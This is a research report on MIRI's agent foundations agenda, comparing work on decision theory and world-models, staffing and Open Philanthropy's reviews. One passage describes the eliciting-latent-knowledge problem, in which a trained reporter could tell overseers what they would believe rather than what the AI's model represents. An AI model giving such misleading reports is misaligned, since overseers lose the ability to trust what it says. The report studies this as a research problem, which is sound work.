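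Wyeth and Hutter considered reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They thought its serious limitation was that it assumes unlimited computing power. This leaves it unclear how reflective AIXI would deal with an agent that improves itself, because an agent that can already compute everything relevant has little to gain from a faster processor.

They also studied *joint AIXI*, a more direct way to make AIXI part of its world. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside, but joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so its own actions become evidence about which program is generating the world. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, though apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter wrote that the presumed failure had motivated reflective AIXI.

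The results were mixed. In one very simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probabilities never settle on this rule. They do settle, here and in every other deterministic environment, if one rescales them so that the probabilities of the options for each next symbol add up to 100%. The failure is also less damaging than it sounds, because it requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI may never choose those actions itself.

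Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, took the approach much further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They studied agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent's behaviour, its environment and any other agents. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' beliefs about one another can be consistent.

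A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description of one agent can be reused for the other. Solomonoff's weights therefore give more probability to universes in which agents resemble each other, so an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what others will do. It cooperates with its exact copy, unlike the agents in *Reflective Oracles*. But this is evidential decision theory, and an agent that follows it pays the blackmailer who sends the scandal letter, so better world-models did not remove the need to choose a decision theory.

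These agents still learn from a sequence of actions and observations and pursue rewards. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) addressed the missing definition more directly. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set, which helps if no single hypothesis describes the world exactly. Each of Kosoy's hypotheses covers both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world is running. If the agent's own program is among them, the agent has located itself without any special input and output channels.

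This comes closer than reflective oracles to explaining what it means for a world to embed an agent. However, the agent's preferences have to be about which computations run, and they must meet a condition called monotonicity, which roughly rules out wanting fewer computations to run. An agent that wants to prevent a particular experience therefore can't express that preference in the obvious way.

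### De Blanc's translation between models

Formal work on ontology identification had begun on a small scale before the agenda. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that replaces its model of the world and finds that its goal no longer refers to anything. In one of his examples, an agent has a goal about temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics. Like Soares later, he thought a reward signal was a poor substitute for a goal about the world itself.

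De Blanc studied models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent takes an action, the world changes state probabilistically, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the state. To translate a goal from an old model to a new one, he looked for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the opposite direction.

If the maps φ and ψ between the two models are good, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. In symbols, de Blanc wanted ψTφ to be close to T′, where T and T′ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the old and new models. He wanted the same in the other direction, and for sensor readings. The total error is the sum of these mismatches,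 measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A simple search program then adjusted φ and ψ to make the error small.

His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

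| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of a new cell is the average value of the old cells it maps to. The old goal gave cell 4 a value of 1 and the others 0, so new cell 5 gets 1 and the rest get 0. The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and new cell 3 about a half. This is reasonable, though there is no obvious answer in that case.

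The translation loses some information. An agent that starts in one of the old middle cells has about an 85% chance of returning to the same cell after translation to the new model and back. The search also got stuck on several inferior maps, even with so few cells. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would require too much computation for large models. He suggested extending it to continuous models, to agents that replace their sensors, and to larger models with internal structure.

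A more basic limit appears when the old model has two states, "diamond in the box" and "box empty", that never change and always give the same sensor readings as each other. Swapping them changes no prediction, so a method that only minimises prediction errors can't determine which state the goal referred to. The corridor is easy because the sensors identify the right end.

### Later work on finding what a goal refers to

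Goals about things that sensors don't show became central to a research problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center presented it in 2021 using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Somebody might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The AI's model may represent the theft, because the AI predicted the tampering, but the owners see only the picture.

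The owners could train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would reward it for right answers in cases where people know the truth. Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the AI's model represents, while the other predicts what a person looking at the picture would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and the owners have no correct answers to train on in those cases. The Center offered prizes for solutions in 2022 and received many proposals, but the general problem remained open.

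John Wentworth and David Lorell asked when a translation between two models must exist. Their *natural latents* are features of a model that meet two conditions. In the simplest case, with two parts of the world, X and Y, a feature *mediates* between them if X and Y are independent once one knows it. It is *redundant* if one can work it out from X alone and also from Y alone. For example, if X and Y are two very long runs of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the bias nearly meets both conditions, because it explains everything the runs have in common and either run is enough to estimate it.

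Now suppose two agents make the same predictions about X and Y but explain them with different hidden features. The first agent's feature R is redundant, and the second agent's feature M mediates. Then M determines R:

1. Once M is known, X and Y are independent.
2. X alone determines R, and so does Y alone.
3. So, given M, R is independent of itself, which is possible only if R has a single value.

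Any model that explains what X and Y have in common must therefore contain R in some form, however strange the model looks. Wentworth and Lorell also showed that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. The theorem partly answers the agenda's question about which models make ontology identification possible. It also explains why one might hope to find something like diamond in an unfamiliar physics, since every large piece of a crystal shows the same structure. But it doesn't show that human goals refer only to features of this kind, and it helps least when the evidence exists in only one place, as it might for a diamond in a sealed vault.

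### Were these problems less tractable?

In 2014, naturalized induction had no simple model to start from. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that some simplifications make a theory easier to work with but too different from what it is supposed to explain. Without AIXI's assumption that an agent is separate from its world, researchers had examples such as the prize box, but no system about which they could prove anything.

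Reflective oracles changed this. Within about a year, researchers had a predictor that could model itself, a version of AIXI that could reason about other agents as powerful as itself, and an answer to the grain of truth problem, which game theorists had worked on since 1993. This fits the tractability explanation, which predicts that results come once researchers have a good tool.

If the explanation were right, more people at MIRI should also have gone on to work on the subject, but MIRI listed no paper devoted to world-models from 2017 to 2020. There were more results to find, since the repaired grain of truth proof and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues both build on the 2015 oracles. The results on joint AIXI are even stronger evidence, because Wyeth and Hutter adapted them directly from theorems published in 2011, so somebody could have proved them before the agenda appeared.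 Wyeth and Hutter described this direct approach to embedding AIXI as "seriously neglected".

Defining what it means for a world to contain an agent seems to have been hard. Kosoy needed a new theory of probability to do it, and her answer restricts which preferences an agent can have. This difficulty is a good explanation for why nobody had solved that part quickly, but a weaker one for why so few people tried the easier parts.

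The lack of a simple model does not adequately explain why ontology identification had so few results. By 2011 de Blanc had an exact method, a working program and a list of extensions, which is roughly what decision theorists had when they started on modal agents. Soares and Fallenstein cited him only for the idea that agents need some explicit way to handle changes in ontology, and MIRI's publication list has no paper that extends his method. The basic theorem about natural latents has a three-step proof, though even a short proof may have been hard to find. The many unsuccessful proposals for eliciting latent knowledge are better evidence that the full problem is difficult, but they came seven years after the agenda. In 2014, hardly anyone had worked on ontology identification long enough to learn how hard it was.

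## MIRI's forecasts, priorities and staffing

MIRI's annual reviews and plans record how much progress its leaders expected on each topic, which topics they planned to prioritize, and whom they hired. These records are better evidence of where MIRI intended to direct its effort than a list of finished papers.

### Predicted and actual progress

MIRI rated its progress in each area for 2015 and 2016 and compared the ratings with its expectations. In the agenda, "error tolerance" covers corrigibility, and "value specification" covers learning what operators want.

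| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak-to-modest |

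MIRI graded its own work on a scale it didn't define. "Weak" and "strong" appear only among the results for 2016, so an outsider can't tell whether "modest-to-strong" progress on Vingean reflection was more or less than "sizable" progress on logical uncertainty. Soares made the 2016 forecasts privately early that year, but MIRI (2016) published them only in August, when it already had the theory of logical induction and was writing it up. He promised to publish later forecasts at the start of the year.

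MIRI's forecasts are a poor measure of difficulty, because a low forecast can mean either that a problem looked hard or that few people were going to work on it. Soares, for example, expected little progress on value specification in 2015 because MIRI had given it low priority. The forecasts are still evidence against the idea that MIRI favoured decision theory because progress there came most easily. In that case, its leaders should have expected more progress on decision theory than on the other topics. They expected and reported modest progress on it two years running, and logical uncertainty did better both times.

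The ratings aren't enough to compare decision theory with world-models, because naturalized induction shares a row with logical uncertainty and ontology identification has no row. The shared rating is probably higher than naturalized induction would have received alone. Reflective oracles counted towards the rating for 2015, but MIRI described that year as "the tail end" of their development. For 2016, MIRI named two main pieces of work in this area, logical induction and Kosoy's optimal estimators, and both addressed logical uncertainty. A separate rating for naturalized induction in 2016 might well have been "limited".

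### What MIRI put first

In 2015, MIRI gave value specification low priority and corrigibility medium priority. It did not rank the four problems of reliable agents against each other, but by elimination its highest priorities must have been among them.

In the August 2016 plan, Soares wrote that MIRI was setting aside Vingean reflection partly because it was "less confident that there's additional low-hanging fruit to be plucked here" without more progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory. He contrasted this with "steady gains" in logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory. This is the tractability explanation, applied to a decision about the coming months. It doesn't help to explain why world-models fell behind, though, since he counted naturalized induction among the topics that were going well.

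His remark also gives some support to the explanation that MIRI saw decision theory as more central. Soares suggested that work on reflection might have to wait for decision theory and logical uncertainty, and he said nothing similar about world-models. That is a reason, not given in the agenda itself, to put decision theory ahead of world-models. However, the remark is only half a sentence in a plan that otherwise treats decision theory and naturalized induction alike.

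MIRI did not always give priority to the problems that seemed more tractable. After a disappointing year of work on corrigibility, it thought the problem might be less tractable than expected, or might first need advances in logical uncertainty. It still made error tolerance a much higher priority for 2016. By then it was more optimistic because of advances in logical uncertainty and new proposals from other researchers, but it had no strong result of its own to build on.

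MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from July 2016, gave a different principle for the 2014 agenda, which was to start with the least understood long-term problems. MIRI expected these to need the most work and to be the most likely to change how researchers saw the whole subject. Following this principle strictly would have meant spending a lot of time on ontology identification. One could defend almost any choice of topic with either "start with what we understand least" or "go where there is low-hanging fruit", so we learn more from how MIRI assigned people than from these principles.

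The announcement introduced the machine-learning agenda, on which MIRI planned to spend about half its research time. The agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and is built fairly directly on existing machine learning. A comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called this scenario "relatively pessimistic" because it leaves little time for research and assumes systems not much more principled than the deep learning of the time.

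MIRI wrote that its work on the two world-model problems had so far been mainly on naturalized induction, and that the new agenda would concentrate more on ontology identification. The relevant topic among the agenda's eight was "generalizable environmental goals", the problem of building a system that pursues a goal about its surroundings instead of one about its sense data.

So in 2016 MIRI had moved ontology identification to another programme, not abandoned it. The count by problem leaves out that programme's papers, so it may miss some of the effort, though there is little sign that it misses much. MIRI made less progress on the new agenda in 2016 than it had expected, and none of the examples in its review is about environmental goals. They concern corrigibility, learning from a continuous stream of data, and how errors spread when humans consult one another.

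### Who was there to do the work

By the middle of 2015, none of the three people who had written most directly about world-models for MIRI was a full-time researcher there. MIRI had started the year with three researchers, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares, who had written the report on world-models, took over the organisation in June. Answering questions that month as So8res, he said he expected to think "lots less about specific math problems". Bensinger, who had written the posts on naturalized induction, was MIRI's research communications manager. De Blanc, who had written the 2011 report on goals and changing models, was not on the team.

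The people MIRI recruited over the next two years brought other interests:

| Researcher | Joined | Related work by the end of 2015 | Assignment in August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Decision theory: FairBots, bargaining | Machine-learning agenda |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Reflective oracles | Leader of the machine-learning agenda |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Decision theory: FairBots with limited computing power | Machine-learning agenda |
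| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Logical uncertainty, some decision theory | 2014 agenda |
| Ryan Carey | September 2016 (planned) | None listed; a data scientist | Machine-learning agenda |
| Abram Demski | Late 2016 or early 2017 (planned) | Logical uncertainty | 2014 agenda |

This fits fairly well with the explanation that the agenda reflected researchers' existing interests. Two of the six had worked on cooperation between programs, and two mainly on logical uncertainty. Taylor's work on the oracles came closest to world-models. None of the six was known for work on ontology identification.

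MIRI's recruiting probably reinforced the pattern. It met promising people at its own workshops, or paid them as "research associates" at other institutions, and later offered some of them jobs. It recruited Garrabrant this way, and also Mihály Bárász, the first-named author of the paper on FairBots, who accepted an offer after the events of summer 2015 but put off joining. Somebody who does well at a workshop on the current topics is likely to keep working on them. If few people were working on world-models when MIRI was recruiting, this method could have reinforced the pattern without anyone deciding against world-models.

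The assignments of August 2016 fit less well with the idea that researchers simply continued with what they liked. Soares's plan put LaVictoire and Critch on the machine-learning agenda, although their preferences would have kept them on decision theory. It also moved Taylor there, who had helped produce nearly all of MIRI's work on naturalized induction since the 2014 agenda. Six people were left to work on logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory: Benya and Kaya Fallenstein, Demski, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The plan doesn't divide the three topics among them, but Demski, Garrabrant and Kosoy had all done their best-known work on logical uncertainty.

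The group was so small that work on a topic could end if one or two people changed roles. MIRI had hoped for about ten core researchers but had only seven, counting assistants, when it reviewed 2016. The only specialist it advertised for was a type theorist, who works on the kind of logic behind many proof-checking programs. The post was for a project to describe such a logic within itself, which is closer to Vingean reflection than to the other three problems. MIRI postponed it while the new researchers settled in.

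Grants don't explain the gap between decision theory and world-models, because the money tied to a single problem was for reflection and corrigibility. The Future of Life Institute promised $250,000 over three years for the whole 2014 agenda and $36,750 for Kumar and Fallenstein's theorem-prover project, which was on reflection. Another funder offered $75,000 for a corrigibility project, but MIRI and Stuart Russell of Berkeley cancelled it because they couldn't hire anyone for it in time.

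Decision theory was an established field with people MIRI could invite to events, an advantage the other problems lacked. In 2015 MIRI helped organise a decision theory conference in Cambridge, and its review lists no comparable event for logical uncertainty, world-models or reflection. But one conference is little evidence of how the researchers spent the rest of the year, and MIRI's decision theory papers of that time came from its own staff and workshops.

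Timesheets would be more direct evidence. MIRI's staff roughly tracked how many hours they worked and on what, but Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, put little weight on the figures, especially for researchers. Garrabrant, for example, had thought of logical induction while walking to work.

### Writing papers, and then writing fewer

Soares took over in 2015 expecting "more engagement with the academic mainstream". A year later MIRI planned to write up its backlog of results to interest researchers in computer science, economics, mathematical logic and decision theory. It knew this would be hard, and described its subject as the part of alignment that least fit academic and industrial incentives.

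In the same plan, Soares listed the hope of drawing machine-learning researchers into alignment as one of several reasons for the new agenda. So an audience did influence MIRI's choice of topics. But that influence moved people away from all four problems, including decision theory, so it doesn't support the publishability explanation.

In October 2016, during the question-and-answer session *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), Soares said that spending too much time on write-ups had been one of MIRI's main mistakes that year. He thought it had been important to get the machine-learning agenda and the paper on logical induction right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. MIRI therefore planned to spend less time on papers in 2017. It also gave lower priority to academic events and paper-writing, and higher priority to the general overviews of alignment that Yudkowsky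 and Soares were writing.

MIRI finished *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which it recommended as an introduction to its other work on decision theory, and left more technical results on the forum. Publishability may well explain this choice within decision theory, because an argument about Death and Damascus has readers in any philosophy department, while a refuted conjecture about proof lengths has very few anywhere. But MIRI responded to a backlog by deciding to write less, which it is unlikely to have done if it chose its topics for their publishability.

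In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. After that date, a lack of papers is weak evidence of a lack of work. MIRI listed no dedicated paper on world-models from 2017 to 2020. The policy could explain the later part of that gap but not 2017, and MIRI went on publishing some work of this kind, such as *Embedded Agency* and *Cartesian Frames*. It seems more likely that MIRI withheld a little work on world-models than a large programme.

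### What became of the research

MIRI's research focused on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, according to its own history as copied by the Longterm Wiki. The organisation was largest in 2020, when it spent $7.7 million. It scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

The decisive change came in 2024, when *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI. Bourgon became chief executive and Soares president. At the end of June the Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but no longer expected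 this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough because AI was advancing so fast.

MIRI's reason for the decision applied to the whole agenda. MIRI didn't say that decision theory had been more disappointing than world-models, or less, so the decision doesn't help compare the four problems. Nor does it show that MIRI had stopped thinking the problems important, since it could still have thought so while doubting that they could be solved in time.

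The researchers have had trouble finding new support. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Comments under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describe a new organization, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. Individuals still seemed likely to apply for funding separately.

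MIRI now works mainly on communication and policy. MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which includes most of its governance work. It also mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", without naming topics. The six new papers in MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), are all from the governance team. In August 2026, Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the United States and China should monitor advanced chips as they do fissile material. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes his 2025 book with Yudkowsky as the point when he gave up on the technical route.

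By contrast, Gretta Duleba, who used to manage MIRI's communications, left the organisation at the start of 2026 and turned to technical research full time. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, insists that MIRI never stopped doing alignment research, though it is a much smaller part of MIRI's work than before. She studies natural abstractions, the line of work behind Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, so her work is now closer to ontology identification than that of almost anyone MIRI hired in 2015.

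## What MIRI researchers and outside reviewers said about the choice

MIRI's researchers explained their choice of problems several more times after 2014, usually because a funder or reader had questioned it. How well these explanations show the original motives depends on who gave them and how long afterwards.

### Soares's accounts in 2015 and 2016

In June 2015, six months after the agenda, Soares named five big open problems that MIRI planned to work on: reasoning well under logical uncertainty, identifying the best available decision (decision theory), learning from inside an environment, finding what a goal refers to in a realistic world-model, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. These cover the agenda's four topics, with the third and fourth problems both belonging to world-models.

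In the same year, Soares set MIRI what he called a very ambitious benchmark, a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. This would be an ideal agent like Hutter's, but one that is part of its own world. He is unlikely to have chosen that target if he thought world-models were peripheral.

Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the five problems within five years. In October 2016 he judged logical induction to be serious progress on two of them, "maybe three", but didn't name them. Logical uncertainty must be one, and reflection is probably another, given how useful MIRI found the theory there. The possible third is probably learning from inside an environment, because that autumn Soares also called logical induction a promising step towards the naturalized AIXI.

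Soares gave his fullest explanation of MIRI's interest in decision theory and logical uncertainty in September 2016, replying to an adviser who had guessed at MIRI's motives. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) described the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes the output of a certain function large, where the input is the agent's next action and the output is how good the universe is if the agent takes that action.

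For the diamond program, the function would take a pressure schedule and return the amount of diamond that would exist if the program chose that schedule. The program needs a theory of logical uncertainty to search for a good schedule, and a decision theory to settle what "if the program chose that schedule" means, because different readings give different functions. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either, even in principle.

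Soares's account is the clearest statement that MIRI saw decision theory and logical uncertainty as central. He gave it 21 months after the agenda, when MIRI was about to publish logical induction, and that success may have influenced what he said. But the agenda had already singled out both topics in 2014, which was odd at the time, and his account would explain why.

It also suggests how world-models could have received less attention without anyone deciding that they mattered less. The function has to contain a description of the universe and a measure of how good it is. Naturalized induction and ontology identification are the problems of supplying these, so anyone who starts with the function has assumed that both are solved. Soares may have expected work on logical uncertainty to help with these problems. He divided uncertainty about the physical world into logical uncertainty about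 what the laws of physics imply and "indexical" uncertainty about where in the universe one is. He thought that good tools for the logical part would probably cover ordinary uncertainty too. Such tools might help the diamond program predict its factory, but they wouldn't help it identify which parts of its model are diamond.

Soares's comments give some support to the tractability explanation. He called the problem of extending probability theory to mathematical facts "surprisingly tractable", although by then he knew about logical induction. His comments count against the publishability explanation, because he wrote that MIRI looked for questions that did not fit naturally into the established subfields of computer science, and that its most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". His examples included logical induction and the work on cooperation through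 Löb's theorem. Soares had a motive to say this, because he was a director who had just received poor reviews, but the agenda's "uncrowded" criterion reflected a similar preference before there were any reviews.

MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles that they couldn't overcome even then. They mostly did not work backwards from an imagined disaster to a research topic. Soares acknowledged that deciding which obstacle to pursue was "very much a question of mathematical intuition". Such intuitions are hard to separate from researchers' existing interests, so his account fits the simplest explanation, that they continued with what interested them.

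### Bensinger's explanation of decision theory

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the reasons people had given for MIRI's approach. One is an explanation that Bensinger wrote in 2017 and posted in 2018. He said that MIRI studied decision theory because counterfactuals, updateless reasoning and coordination were confusing, and the confusion revealed gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. He added that MIRI was not trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic".

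Bensinger compared this with probability theory. He said someone might use trial and error to build a machine that reasons well about probabilities, just as evolution produced people who could do so without understanding the theory. But the designer would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs were promising or to find the root cause of a fault. He also quoted Soares's comparison that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the inverse-square law of gravity, but is much easier for an engineer who knows the law.

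These comparisons explain why decision theory belongs on a list of basic problems, but not why it should get more work than other problems on the list. Naturalized induction reveals a similar gap in understanding, because nobody knows how an ideal learner should reason about a world that contains it.

Bensinger later went further and wrote that the main reason for the work was never a fear that people would wrongly accept causal decision theory and build it into their systems. This is hard to reconcile with the agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein warned that developers might settle for causal reasoning, though they may not have considered this their main reason. Because of this tension, and because Bensinger did not write the agenda, his account is better evidence of how MIRI understood its work by the late 2010s than of its reasons in 2014.

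In November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris took questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, stressing that he spoke for himself and would not have colleagues check his answers. A commenter there suggested that MIRI and academic philosophers meant different things by "decision theory", because MIRI wanted a procedure to build into machines and philosophers wanted to know what makes a choice rational. Bensinger replied that MIRI was more interested in general truths about good reasoning than in specifying an algorithm. If so, its decision theory work was close enough to philosophy to appear in philosophy journals, and a lack of suitable journals is a poor explanation for why so little of it did.

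Two years later, MIRI was still discussing the subject with its funder. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between Demski, Garrabrant and Bensinger of MIRI, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, and Ben Pace of LessWrong. Bensinger's introductory notes explain that Yudkowsky proposed "timeless decision theory" in 2010, but that it failed in some dilemmas and was replaced by updateless and functional decision theory. In one such dilemma, *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, provided it predicted that the agent would pay when asked. Each theory's failures gave MIRI's researchers a definite problem to fix, which helps to explain why they kept working on decision theory after 2010.

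### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

Beckstead had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, the most thorough outside review of this research described in this report. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. According to Open Philanthropy, four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflection, which left none about decision theory or world-models.

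When selecting papers for the review, Open Philanthropy wanted work by newer staff, to help it judge what additional researchers might contribute, and wanted to avoid collaborations with Christiano, one of its advisers. MIRI also submitted the paper on the grain of truth problem, the closest of its submissions to world-models, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the review's criteria.

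The absence of decision theory is harder to explain by the conditions alone, because Critch was a new employee and his paper on FairBots with limited computing power was recent enough. Soares later said that if he had been choosing papers for technical impressiveness, he might have replaced two of those on logical uncertainty with Critch's paper and the one on the grain of truth problem. MIRI therefore seems to have considered its recent decision theory easier to present to outsiders than logical uncertainty, but less important. This gives the publishability explanation some support, but only for MIRI's choice of which results to show, not which problems to study.

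Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

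Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews in advance. Soares gave the following probabilities for the outside reviewers' reactions:

| Result | Good | Indifferent | Bad | Actual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Correct, but not very interesting |
| Online learning with delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little new, with gaps in the proofs |
| Kosoy's optimal estimators | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
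| Theorem prover that reasons about itself | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

He predicted the general tone of the reviews on logical uncertainty well, but underestimated how much reviewers would like the theorem-prover paper, which was their favorite. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer claimed to have found several.

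### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-prover paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, but pointed out that nobody had yet used them in a program that updates itself.

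One adviser thought this paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected advanced systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so that Gödel's and Löb's theorems would not be an obstacle in this form. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates some underlying method, and if that method fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too.

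The paper on inductive coherence got a less favorable reception. One computer scientist doubted that its conditions were right for a reasoner with limited resources, and noted that its algorithm takes "double-exponential" time, roughly 2 raised to the power 2^*n*. For *n* = 6, that is about 18 billion billion steps. Soares answered that earlier ideals could not be computed at all, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress. More seriously, an adviser objected that the conditions allow a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself after more computation. Such a system could be dangerous if it had to act before correcting itself.

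The third paper was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. Suppose a new question comes up every day, and the answer to question *n* takes 2^*n* days to arrive. After 1,000 days, only the first nine answers have arrived, too few to tell which of several forecasters is best. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore assumed that one forecaster in the group was always as good as possible, and proved that their algorithm eventually matched it.

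An outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. A second reviewer asked why the researchers had not used the standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that this method fails when many questions depend on one coin toss. A single lucky toss can then give a forecaster who always says "heads" a long run of successes, and the method gives that forecaster more weight. The second reviewer also listed errors in the proofs, and Taylor published clarifications.

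Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own. MIRI valued them as a pair because they divided the problem in a way that led to logical induction. By Soares's account, the proof for the third paper took less than a week, and the impressive step was Garrabrant's recognition that there were two separate problems. The reviewers had judged how hard each result was to prove, while MIRI saw dividing the problem as its achievement.

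Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy that he expected useful techniques to have simple cores that reviewers could believe they would have thought of themselves. He took a complicated proof by MIRI as a sign that it was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. This may well be true of some research, but it makes the work very hard to evaluate, because a reviewer could be unimpressed by either a deep idea or a trivial one.

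### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda. It compared all the reviewed work with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

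Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and because few others were working on risks from AI. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser, but he had also worked with MIRI.

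The verdict on progress is much better supported for logical uncertainty than for the agenda as a whole, because four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. The verdict does not compare decision theory with world-models. Open Philanthropy's opinion later improved. A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 that the next review would not be more favourable. The critic lost and paid the money to MIRI at the winner's request.

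Soares attributed most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He expected more difficulty than the advisers did in aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. He was also more confident than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Neither belief is a reason to prefer one of the four problems over another.

### Dewey's estimate

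Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of the four problems in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI system should reason. He also thought basic science had an excellent record of discovering things nobody could have predicted. But he estimated only about a 25% chance that this work would apply to early advanced AI systems.

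His main reason was that he knew of no complete set of axioms for an AI system that had helped anyone design or repair a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to what MIRI wanted, but they did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he considered a much weaker kind of success. Describing a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail.

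Dewey would also have expected more support from AI researchers if the work were very promising. Given both points, he gave the work about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and people did relatively little other alignment research. After considering the alternatives, he lowered the figure to about 10%.

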